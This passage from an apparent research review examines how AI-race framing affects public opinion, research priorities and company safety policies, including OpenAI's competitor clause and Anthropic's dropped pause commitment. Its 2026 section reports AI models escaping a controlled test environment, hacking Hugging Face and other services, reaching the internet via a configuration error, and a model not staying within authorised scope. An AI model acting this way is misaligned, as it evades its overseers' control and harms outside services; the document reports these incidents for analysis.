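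Fernández Domingos and Han then added the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, which chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. People may therefore respond to a large difference in danger even if they ignore a smaller one. But this group joined later and was 69 percent South African, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The difference in how often the groups chose Unsafe was no longer statistically significant in an analysis that allowed for nationality, other personal characteristics and paired players' influence on each other.

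Fernández Domingos and Han found the results they emphasise by exploring the data after these predictions had failed. The clearest result is that players tended to copy an unsafe rival. In one analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just done so (a log-odds coefficient of 0.832). A player who would choose Unsafe half the time after a rival's Safe choice would therefore choose it about 70 percent of the time after an Unsafe one.

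Other analyses of the data give smaller numbers. In a more detailed analysis, the odds ratio was 1.8 for players who had just chosen Safe and were roughly level with their rival. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance a type of analysis that allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the game. It gives a ratio of only about 1.3 for players who had just chosen Safe, which narrowly misses statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players were reckless anyway. Researchers could check this by pairing people with a computer that chooses at random, because its Unsafe choices could not be a reaction to the player.

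The evidence on falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and was no longer significant when the analysis left out the player's first choice. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate is in the opposite direction, with those further ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. These results give a little support to the model by Stafford and colleagues, in which a state that is slightly behind takes the most risk.

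### Separating the race from the talk

Every pair in this experiment was competing, so there was no comparison group without a race. Unsafe choices also paid more in each round, whatever the rival did. A player with no interest in winning could therefore have chosen Unsafe just for the money. Everyone read the same instructions, so the experiment cannot show whether words such as "supremacy" made players bolder.

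Earlier experiments compare different kinds of contests. According to Fernández Domingos and Han's review, people often take more risks when the winner takes a larger share of the prize or when their own chance of winning is low. The results vary with the rules and with whether people have won or lost before. These experiments make it more plausible that race conditions encourage risk-taking, but few study a long race in which risky moves both speed a player up and add to the danger.

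A larger version of the 2026 experiment could separate the effects of race messages and competition by using four groups. In two groups, players would compete for a prize that only the faster one could win. In the other two, players would earn money for their own progress. Under each payment scheme, one group would read about a race for supremacy and the other about developing a product. If players with identical payoffs took more risks after reading about a race, the wording would be responsible. If competing for the prize increased risk-taking under both sets of instructions, race conditions could do harm even without race messages.

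The setback in the experiment also fell only on the player who took the risk, as in Han's earlier models. Players might be more careful if their choices could hurt strangers, or less careful if strangers bore most of the harm. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge this limit, and that a short game between two people leaves out regulators, reputations and the many other companies in a real market.

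### Safety and innovation in seven countries

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States to choose between hypothetical proposals for regulating AI in a December 2025 survey. Each proposal aimed at either innovation or safety, put either governments or technology companies in charge, and worked at either national or international level. In this method, called a conjoint experiment, researchers vary all the features at once and compare many choices to estimate how much each feature matters when people judge a proposal as a whole.

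Safety had the largest effect on people's choices. They were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that aimed at safety than one that aimed at innovation (about 56 percent against 44). The gaps for government control and for international rules were only about a quarter as large. The preference for safety was about equally strong for proposals on AI in the workplace, in policing and in war, although fear of a rival might be expected to matter most in war.

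The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and too small in China to be statistically significant (p = 0.072). Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones, Americans had no clear preference, and respondents in the other five countries preferred international rules. That could make it harder to win domestic support for an agreement between China and the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg did not test whether people answered this way because they thought their country was in a race.

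None of the features mentioned a rival, so the experiment shows what people want when safety competes with innovation in general. Some might choose differently if they thought safety meant losing to China.

### Polls that ask people to choose

In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), which covers 2,000 adults, 72 percent rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and 37 percent gave it a 10. People who knew more about AI thought leadership was more important, but they were no more worried than others about China taking the lead. RAND concludes that Americans agree with the White House that winning the race should be a top national priority. The survey does not establish this, because it did not ask people to rank AI against other priorities, and they might have rated many others just as highly.

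A more recent survey found less enthusiasm. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 percent of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, and another 34 percent called it somewhat important. The two surveys used different scales, so the lower figure does not show that opinion changed. Among people aged 65 and over, 56 percent chose one of the top two answers, compared with 26 percent of those under 30.

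Pew Research Center also asked who was ahead. Thirty-six percent said China, 12 percent said the United States, and a third were not sure. Women were more likely than men to think China was ahead (41 percent against 31) but less likely to think American leadership very or extremely important (36 percent against 50). Democrats differed from Republicans in the same way. This pattern does not fit what people who use a race frame often expect, which is that listeners who think they are behind will demand more haste. These comparisons between groups do not rule out such an effect on individuals, but they suggest that other attitudes matter more.

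In April 2026, the polling company Change Research asked voters what they would give up to stay ahead, which neither survey had covered. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of the 2,702 registered voters polled preferred stricter rules on AI even if China might take the lead as a result. Republicans were less keen on regulation than other voters, but even with this risk, more of them supported it than opposed it.

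The company's earlier survey, from March 2025, shows that the two sets of answers are compatible. Most voters wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress, and most also wanted stricter rules at home, even if these made American companies less competitive. A lobbyist for the race and an opponent of it could each claim public support by quoting only one of these results. Zhang and Dafoe similarly found in 2018 that people saw little conflict between military investment and cooperation.

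The way a poll describes the trade-off also affects the answer. In a June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, 75 percent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be first, TIME reported. The poll described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. It described the fast option only as a chance to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. An organisation that favours speed could probably have obtained a different result by mentioning adversaries in the fast option instead.

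Interested groups also pay for polls that compare the popularity of separate aims. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes one that the Human Artistry Campaign commissioned, which represents actors, musicians, writers and others whose work AI threatens. More people supported AI guardrails and copyright protection than thought it important for America to lead China in technology. This fits the Change Research result, but people can support a rule without having considered its drawbacks.

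Even when a poll question presents the trade-off in a balanced way, the choice is hypothetical. Voters give up nothing by saying yes to stricter rules, and the possible loss to China is vague. They might change their minds if a Chinese company clearly overtook every American one, or if an AI accident killed people at home.

### The people who make the decisions

All these studies used participants from the general public, but researchers, executives and officials decide how much testing an AI system gets. General searches found no experiment that tried race messages on any of those three groups, though a more specialised search might find one.

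Results from the public may not apply to executives and officials. Lundgren and Tallberg compared ordinary respondents with well-educated people who had high incomes and managerial or professional jobs. The second group still preferred safety to innovation, but less strongly. Executives and officials also have more reason than online survey respondents to listen to a race message, because it may affect their budgets or their companies' profits.

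Such an experiment would be practical. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers and the public to imagine working at a technology company that had built an AI model they believed to have subjective experience, and to say whether they supported the project. Different groups read versions with or without safeguards. The researchers were on average 0.29 points more supportive than the public on a scale from −2 to +2. A similar study could tell some researchers that a rival was close behind, tell others nothing about rivals, and ask both groups how long they would spend testing a model before release.

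## What race framing has done to research priorities

Grant records, conference papers and surveys of researchers are better evidence of how scientists spend their careers than polls and experiments, which record only how people answer questions about a rival. Since 2017, talk of a race with China could have affected research by bringing in money, changing what people study, breaking up collaborations or encouraging secrecy. The best studies of these effects are about collaboration, and they cover science in general rather than AI.

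### Military budgets

American scientists won funding by appealing to national rivalry long before AI. Thorp (2022), in *The China Initiative must end*, writes that since Vannevar Bush argued for federal research funding in 1945, advocates have promised Congress economic, medical and military success. People who mention China in a budget document may therefore do so as much from habit as from fear.

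Pentagon officials have named rivals when launching AI programmes. In the April 2017 memo that created Project Maven, which uses AI to analyse drone video, the deputy defence secretary Robert Work wrote that the department needed AI to keep its advantage over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, who then held the same post, announced Replicator, a plan to put thousands of cheap autonomous systems into service within 18 to 24 months. She said they would help overcome China's biggest military advantage, the number of its ships, missiles and people. The department planned to spend about $500 million a year on Replicator for two years.

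The department's annual request for AI more than doubled in three years, then stayed at $1.8 billion for 2025. For 2026 it requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, a category made up mostly of uncrewed vehicles, so the increase does not mean that AI research grew sevenfold.

Military AI funding probably has less influence on AI researchers than Strategic Computing had in the 1980s, because companies now pay for most work on frontier models. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI over several years is about seven times the Pentagon's AI request for 2025. Much of the military money also buys equipment rather than research.

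### Safety papers at the main conferences

Safety's share of new AI papers has grown as race talk has spread, whereas one would expect it to shrink if race talk were driving out safety research. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found that safety papers rose from 0.5 percent of the papers accepted by ten leading conferences in 2020 (34 papers) to 1.5 percent in 2023 and 6.4 percent in 2025 (1,282 papers).

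Silva collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers and had a language model sort them into four groups: safety, ethics, reliability, and everything else. "Safety" meant research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems. Silva then had the model recheck the safety and ethics papers with more detailed instructions, and dropped those in which safety or ethics was only a side issue.

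To check the sorting, Silva had a second model from a different family repeat it on samples. The two models agreed 98 percent of the time on whether a paper belonged in the safety or ethics groups, but less often on whether the subject was a main concern or a side issue. One author examined the disagreements on the most important labels and sided with the first model in 73 percent of them.

Silva's definition of safety may explain part of the growth. Silva counted an attack on a language model as safety research, but an attack on a narrow image-recognition model as reliability research. A researcher who switched from tricking image classifiers to tricking chatbots would therefore have moved into the safety group while doing much the same work. Between 2020 and 2025, the yearly number of safety papers rose by about 1,250, while the number of other papers in the field rose by about 12,000.

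Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training account for 72 percent of the safety papers. A company can use much of this work to make a chatbot more obedient and easier to sell, so it has reason to support the work even during a race. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers over the six years were mainly about controlling untrustworthy AI, deception by AI systems, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. That number understates the work on these subjects, because Silva left out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, where much of it appears.

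Silva mainly asked whether safety research overlooks harm to Black people, and found that none of the safety abstracts named Black communities. About 11 percent mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of the ethics abstracts. Silva argues that safety has overshadowed ethics. Ethics papers held a fairly steady share across all ten conferences, but at the seven machine-learning and language conferences their share had fallen to 4.2 percent by 2025, compared with 6.4 percent for safety. Silva traces the narrowness of safety research to the movement's intellectual roots and does not blame competition with China.

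These figures are hard to reconcile with the simple claim that racing crowds out safety research. Safety research might still have grown faster without a race, and a count of papers does not measure how much time a company spends testing its products.

### Scientists with ties to China

In late 2018 the US Department of Justice launched the China Initiative to stop Chinese economic espionage. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that in practice it mostly targeted academic scientists of Chinese origin, typically for failing to disclose links with Chinese institutions in federal grant applications. The department openly investigated about 150 academics and charged about two dozen. Police arrested Gang Chen, a prominent engineer at MIT, in January 2021, and his research group broke up. Prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later.

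The department ended the programme in February 2022. Physics World's *Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome* quotes the department as citing "perceptions that it unfairly painted Chinese Americans" and other residents of Chinese origin as disloyal.

The China Initiative was a law-enforcement programme, so its effects cannot be attributed to race framing alone. But officials who describe China as a rival in a technological race give prosecutors and universities a reason to treat ordinary collaboration as a leak of technology. Several research groups have tried to measure the programme's effects on the scientists involved.

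*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared two groups of US-based scientists, matched so that their careers looked alike before the tensions: 6,926 who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013, and 13,685 who had collaborated only with other countries. From 2019, the scientists with Chinese co-authors received on average 17.5 percent less federal funding a year than the others. By the end of 2021, 8 percent of them had stopped publishing, compared with 5 percent of the other group. These losses were concentrated in engineering and computing and in the mathematical and physical sciences.

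The scientists with Chinese co-authors were also more likely to change subject. Li and colleagues measured this by comparing the journals cited in each scientist's new and old papers. Many had changed direction before they received any new grant, so new funding was not the only reason. Gang Chen moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics.

Changing subject seems to have protected the funding of some scientists with Chinese co-authors. Those who switched received about as much federal money as comparable scientists without Chinese co-authors, while those who did not fell behind. But switching did not help scientists of Asian descent or those early in their careers. In the fields that lost the most people, such as nanotechnology and digital hardware, those who switched lost even more funding. Scientists chose whether to switch, so those who did may have differed in other ways, such as having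 more contacts in other fields.

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) studied a parallel set of investigations by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. By July 2021 these had involved at least 214 scientists, and about 90 percent of the cases concerned China. The study compared 35,140 life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with 78,086 whose foreign collaborators were all in other countries. After 2018 the first group published 2.1 percent fewer biomedical papers than expected from the comparison, and their papers received about 10 percent fewer citations.

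The pandemic makes these results harder to interpret, because China's borders were closed for much of the period. Jia and colleagues point out that the decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, and was larger in fields that depended more on NIH money and Chinese collaborators. They interviewed 12 scientists, several of whom said they were less willing to start projects with colleagues in China and had moved to other topics as a result.

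### Fear and departures

Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. They did the survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum, which scholars had founded in response to Chen's arrest. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 percent now wanted to avoid applying for them, and engineers and computer scientists were especially likely to say so. Yet 89 percent wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

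The sample was not random, and frightened or angry people had more reason to take part. Xie and colleagues warn that this probably exaggerates the programme's effects, although two similar surveys gave consistent results.

The survey also suggests that official rhetoric added to the fear, though fewer people mentioned it than mentioned government investigations. When Xie and colleagues asked why people felt unsafe, 67 percent pointed to government investigations of Chinese-origin researchers, 65 percent to anti-Asian hate and violence, and 38 percent to American officials' frequent attacks on the Chinese government or its policies.

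Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, give more weight to the general atmosphere. They found that the output of ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States fell by 8 to 11 percent and that these researchers left at a 10 percent higher rate. They argue that formal policy changes cannot explain all of this and that perceived hostility deterred people. Hostility can come from a politician's speech, an insult in the street or a colleague's arrest, so the result does not isolate the effect of race framing. NBER's summary of the research, *US-China, STEM Researchers, and Students*, lists anti-China rhetoric from politicians alongside the investigations and trade barriers.

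Before 2018, research money and prestige were already drawing growing numbers of scientists back to China. By 2018, junior scientists were returning at four to five times the 2005–2010 rate, and in most fields this rose to five to six times by 2021. The Stanford research centre SCCEI, summarising the published version of the study by Xie and colleagues, reports that departures rose by 75 percent after the China Initiative began and that two-thirds of those who left went to China. Some of that increase would have happened anyway. The number who returned was still very small compared with the number who stayed.

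Zhu Songchun, one of those who returned, later urged China to pursue AGI as it had once pursued the atomic bomb. When he announced that he was leaving the University of California, Los Angeles, Chinese social media users widely shared an article that thanked Donald Trump and the China Initiative for sending such people home. He may have gone mainly for the opportunities in Beijing. But if American pressure contributed to his decision, a policy meant to protect America's lead helped give China one of its leading advocates of an AI race.

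### What developers keep secret

Leading AI companies now say less about how they build their models, and at least one has given competition as a reason. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data, hardware and methods because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun to delay papers on generative AI by six months if it considered them strategically important.

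These decisions concerned rival companies at least as much as rival countries. A company in a profitable market would have reason to keep trade secrets even if nobody called the market a race. AI researchers as a whole also show no sign of having stopped publishing. The ten conferences in Silva's study accepted nearly three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, though more papers about small models would not make up for missing details about the largest ones.

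People have used competition with China to argue both for secrecy, as Leopold Aschenbrenner did, and for openness. The White House's 2025 Action Plan encouraged American developers to release models that anyone can download, partly because such models could become global standards. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already released its R1 model this way and published a paper on its method. As in the dispute over chip sales, one side prioritises spreading American technology and the other prioritises reaching AGI first.

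### Refusing military work

In 2018 Google employees discovered that their company was working on Project Maven. More than 3,000 of them signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons.

The protest changed what Google did, but the Pentagon continued Maven with other companies. Palantir became a leading contractor and in 2024 won a $480 million contract for a later version of the system. Like the founders of AI laboratories, Google's managers could say that somebody else would do the work anyway. The protesters could answer that a company with Google's talent was hard to replace and that they were responsible for their own work even if others would do it.

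In February 2025, Google withdrew its promise not to develop AI for weapons. Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika said that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead it. Google used this race framing to justify dropping a restriction that its own staff had won. It also had a commercial reason, since its competitors were by then selling AI to the armed forces.

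The protest made AI professionals seem more opposed to military work than they were. In a CSET survey of 160 US AI professionals, published in 2020, fewer than a quarter felt negative about working on Pentagon-funded AI research. Baobao Zhang, Allan Dafoe and four colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and reported in 2021 that a majority strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons but far fewer objected to work on military logistics. Both surveys predate ChatGPT and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so opinion may have changed. The results suggest that researchers care more about what a system will do than about who pays for it. If so, race framing would have the most influence on projects that researchers already find acceptable.

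### Competition and quality in structural biology

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measures how much worse research becomes when scientists fear a rival in structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Nobody has measured this in AI research. Structural biology suits the question unusually well because scientists deposit each structure in a public database, which records when they collected the data and scores how well the model fits the evidence. Hill and Stein could therefore judge how carefully a team had worked without relying on the fame of the result.

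They first estimated each protein's "potential", the number of citations its structure would probably attract, from facts known before work on it started. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. Teams working on the more promising proteins were over 60 percent more likely to be racing another team and finished about two and a half months sooner. Their structures scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower for quality.

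The quality gap alone does not show that competition was responsible, because important proteins might be harder to model. When Hill and Stein accounted for each protein's size, the gap shrank by only about a tenth. They also compared ordinary laboratories with structural genomics groups, whose job is to map as many proteins as possible. These groups publish papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other scientists, and have less to lose if somebody else comes first. If important proteins were just harder to model, both kinds of laboratory should have had the same trouble with them.

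The table compares high-potential structures with low-potential ones for each kind of laboratory, using Hill and Stein's estimates.

| Laboratory | Difference in time | Difference in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laboratories | 2.5 months faster | 0.65 standard deviations lower |
| Structural genomics groups | 1.8 months slower | 0.26 standard deviations lower |
| Gap between them | 4.3 months | 0.39 standard deviations |

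Structural genomics groups, which cared less about being first, spent extra time on promising proteins, while ordinary laboratories spent less. Hill and Stein treat the last row as their best estimate of the effect of competition. It may be too low, because structural genomics groups still care somewhat about being first. The estimate assumes that any hidden difficulty of promising proteins affects both kinds of laboratory equally.

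In a randomised survey experiment, Hill and Stein also asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Some read that another team was almost certainly doing the same work, and others that this was very unlikely. Those who expected a rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others, and would do slightly fewer quality checks (a 3.4 percent drop on an index of six checks). A larger survey of scientists in ten fields, from ecology to optics, gave similar results in most of them.

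This experiment comes close to testing how race framing affects researchers, because it changed only what they believed about a rival. It suggests that a false report of a competitor could make scientists hurry. But the project was imaginary, fewer than one in ten of the scientists contacted completed the survey, and none of the ten fields was computer science. The rival was also another team pursuing the same discovery, which is a more immediate threat than a foreign country.

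Scientists rush to publish first even though coming second is not a disaster. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams that lost a race to publish were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish at all, though they received less attention. A modest first-mover advantage may therefore be enough to make people careless, even if nobody believes the winner will dominate the world.

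Hill and Stein name three conditions for their results to hold in another field. Researchers must agree on which projects are promising, they must lose something by coming second, and less time must lead to worse work. AI developers largely meet the first two, since they pursue many of the same capabilities and lose customers and prestige when a rival gets there first. The third probably holds for testing, which depends on steady effort, but less well for discoveries that depend on a lucky idea.

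Haste would cause different problems in AI. A poor protein structure is less useful for designing drugs, and another team usually has to repeat the experiment to improve it. Hill and Stein estimate that this repetition has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. An AI company can often correct a released model with an update, which is much cheaper than growing a new protein crystal, but the update cannot undo a cyberattack already carried out with the first version.

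## What competition has done to safety practice in AI companies

AI companies have no public database of their safety tests, so outsiders cannot measure how carefully a company tested a model. They rely on policies, announcements, resignations and leaks. Written policies are the best evidence, because they commit the company and anyone can compare the old version with the new one. Announcements are weaker, since the company chooses what to reveal. Former employees know more than outsiders but often describe only a general mood, and those who left unhappy have the most reason to speak. Press reports from unnamed sources are the hardest to check.

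### OpenAI's competitor clause

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models become more dangerous. The April 2025 version covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model counts as "High" if, for example, it could help someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. It counts as "Critical" if it brings a new kind of danger, for example because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without human help. OpenAI promised not to release a High model without adequate safeguards, and to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified strict enough safeguards.

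OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company lower its safety requirements in an area if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

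The reasoning is sound for some dangers. If a rival's model will teach anyone to make a nerve agent, a terrorist whom OpenAI's model refuses can use the rival's, so the refusal prevents little. But a model that escapes its developer's control adds a separate chance of an accident, however careless the rival has been. OpenAI applies the same clause to both kinds of danger, and only its own judgement of the overall risk would stop it from relaxing its controls against a model escaping.

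The promise to remain more protective than the rival is also weak. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 95 percent of dangerous requests and a rival's blocked 20 percent, OpenAI could drop to 25 percent and still keep that promise.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models in its ordinary decisions about whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The three conditions do not apply to these decisions, so a rival's carelessness could affect a release without OpenAI saying so.

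OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* described the clause as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape", without naming a company or country. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of a separate decision to stop requiring tests for disinformation. OpenAI said it made that decision because persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, so competition was not its stated reason for every requirement it loosened that month.

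The clause is good evidence that OpenAI thought competition might one day lead it to lower its safeguards. But OpenAI does not appear to have announced any use of the clause, so the clause is not evidence that competition has had this effect.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment.

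Anthropic blamed a collective action problem in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic changed a written safety rule because of what it expected rivals to do. This is the clearest recorded case of a belief about a race affecting a safety policy. The belief may well have been right, since several companies were training models of similar ability and no law required them all to stop together.

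Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. First, if it has such a model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if every competitor with such a model has strong protections, Anthropic will wait until its own are at least as good.

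Neither promise covers a close race with a careless rival. Suppose Anthropic and another company are each a month away from such a model, and the other company has skipped its safety tests. Anthropic has no clear lead and the other company is not careful, so Anthropic is free to go ahead, though it could still choose to pause. Close races are the most dangerous kind in the Armstrong–Bostrom–Shulman model, and the kind that people who use race frames usually describe.

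The policy lists Anthropic's own plans beside its recommendations for the whole industry, which gives a rough idea of how much caution the company will not promise by itself. One entry concerns AI that could help expert teams create new biological or chemical weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses of its models. It recommends that developers in general go further and show that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal the model or reliably defeat its safeguards.

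In return, Anthropic required itself to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and to publish safety goals, which it distinguishes from "hard commitments". If it decides to proceed largely because other developers would create the danger anyway, the report must be approved by both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the directors. According to Anthropic's changelog, an April revision let the trust request outside reviews of these reports and approve the choice of reviewers. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

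Anthropic's executives openly gave competition as a reason for the change. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, chief science officer Jared Kaplan told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

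Some critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some of them now consider laboratories' safety commitments worthless. He thinks blaming competitive pressure for the change oversimplifies it but does not seem wrong. Online commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagreed about whether the old promise had ever been unconditional. One argued that if Anthropic had meant to pause only when others did, it could have written that originally.

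The loss of trust could matter as much as the change itself. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a promise to move slowly works only if rivals believe it. After February 2026, companies had less reason to believe each other's promises to do so.

### Pauses and withheld releases in 2026

Later that year OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July, during a test, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models on research tasks that let them execute code or reach the internet. It soon restored code execution in a more limited and secure form, then checked the affected projects one by one.

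For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

In its account of the pause, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the models being monitored. It also moved safety research to the new, more secure systems first, while many other projects waited.

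OpenAI found on 7 August that Astra, an unreleased model, might have Critical cyber capabilities. It slowed work on the model and told the White House that the release would be late. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

But much of OpenAI's work continued, including smaller training runs. OpenAI had also expected, in its 2025 framework, to update its rules before any model became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting them eleven days after it found that Astra might have reached that level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning, announced Astra's release, confirmed that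 the model was Critical, and described stronger protections against harmful cyber activity.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, this pause covered the training of its most capable models and lasted 11 days, until 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its own research systems. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The company now trains its most advanced models without internet access.

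OpenAI also held back a finished model. Reuters reported in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had held the model back to meet its safety standards, and said that its new requirements slowed the pace of releases.

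Anthropic at first presented itself as not needing such a pause. In August it argued that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that had led OpenAI to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed in "Improving our alignment and security efforts" (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In November Dario Amodei announced in a post that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article, reproduces the post.

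Anthropic delayed a model nine months after giving up its promise to pause. OpenAI's rules required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards, but it kept working on parts of Astra while it strengthened its safeguards. These cases suggest that written policies, though easier to verify than conduct, do not predict it very well.

Meta also delayed a Muse model. Mark Zuckerberg cited safety and security concerns but implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, according to "Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns" (ETV Bharat, September 2026). A company that opposes outside limits has an obvious reason to publicise its own restraint, but the delay may still have been necessary.

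In an earlier example, OpenAI twice delayed a model whose files anyone would be able to download. Somatirtha reports in *OpenAI Pulls Brakes on Open-Weight AI Model* that Sam Altman wanted more safety tests before the second planned date. A developer cannot recall such a model once people have copied it, so any testing has to happen before release.

These delays are hard to reconcile with the strongest form of race framing, in which a few weeks could decide the outcome. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted a total of 25 days, about a fifth of the four months between its release of o1 and DeepSeek's release of R1. Anthropic's six-week delay was about a third of that gap. Both companies evidently thought they could lose that much time, or that carrying on would be worse.

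OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence of caution because both followed failures it had not prevented. It had to repair its systems, and governments and customers were watching. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also used the prospect of similar models elsewhere as a reason to hurry safety work. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that he spoke of urgency "to prepare for the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI".

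### What departing staff have said

Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team responsible for controlling AI far more capable than people, left in May 2024. He had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities and thought safety had come second to "shiny products". A company can neglect safety to please customers without fearing any particular rival, so this complaint was not necessarily about racing, though people often list him among researchers who resigned over it.

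When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused the industry of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards superintelligence. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and said that neither company was acting responsibly. ABC11's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) also reports his warning that some developers believe AI could threaten human life by the end of the decade.

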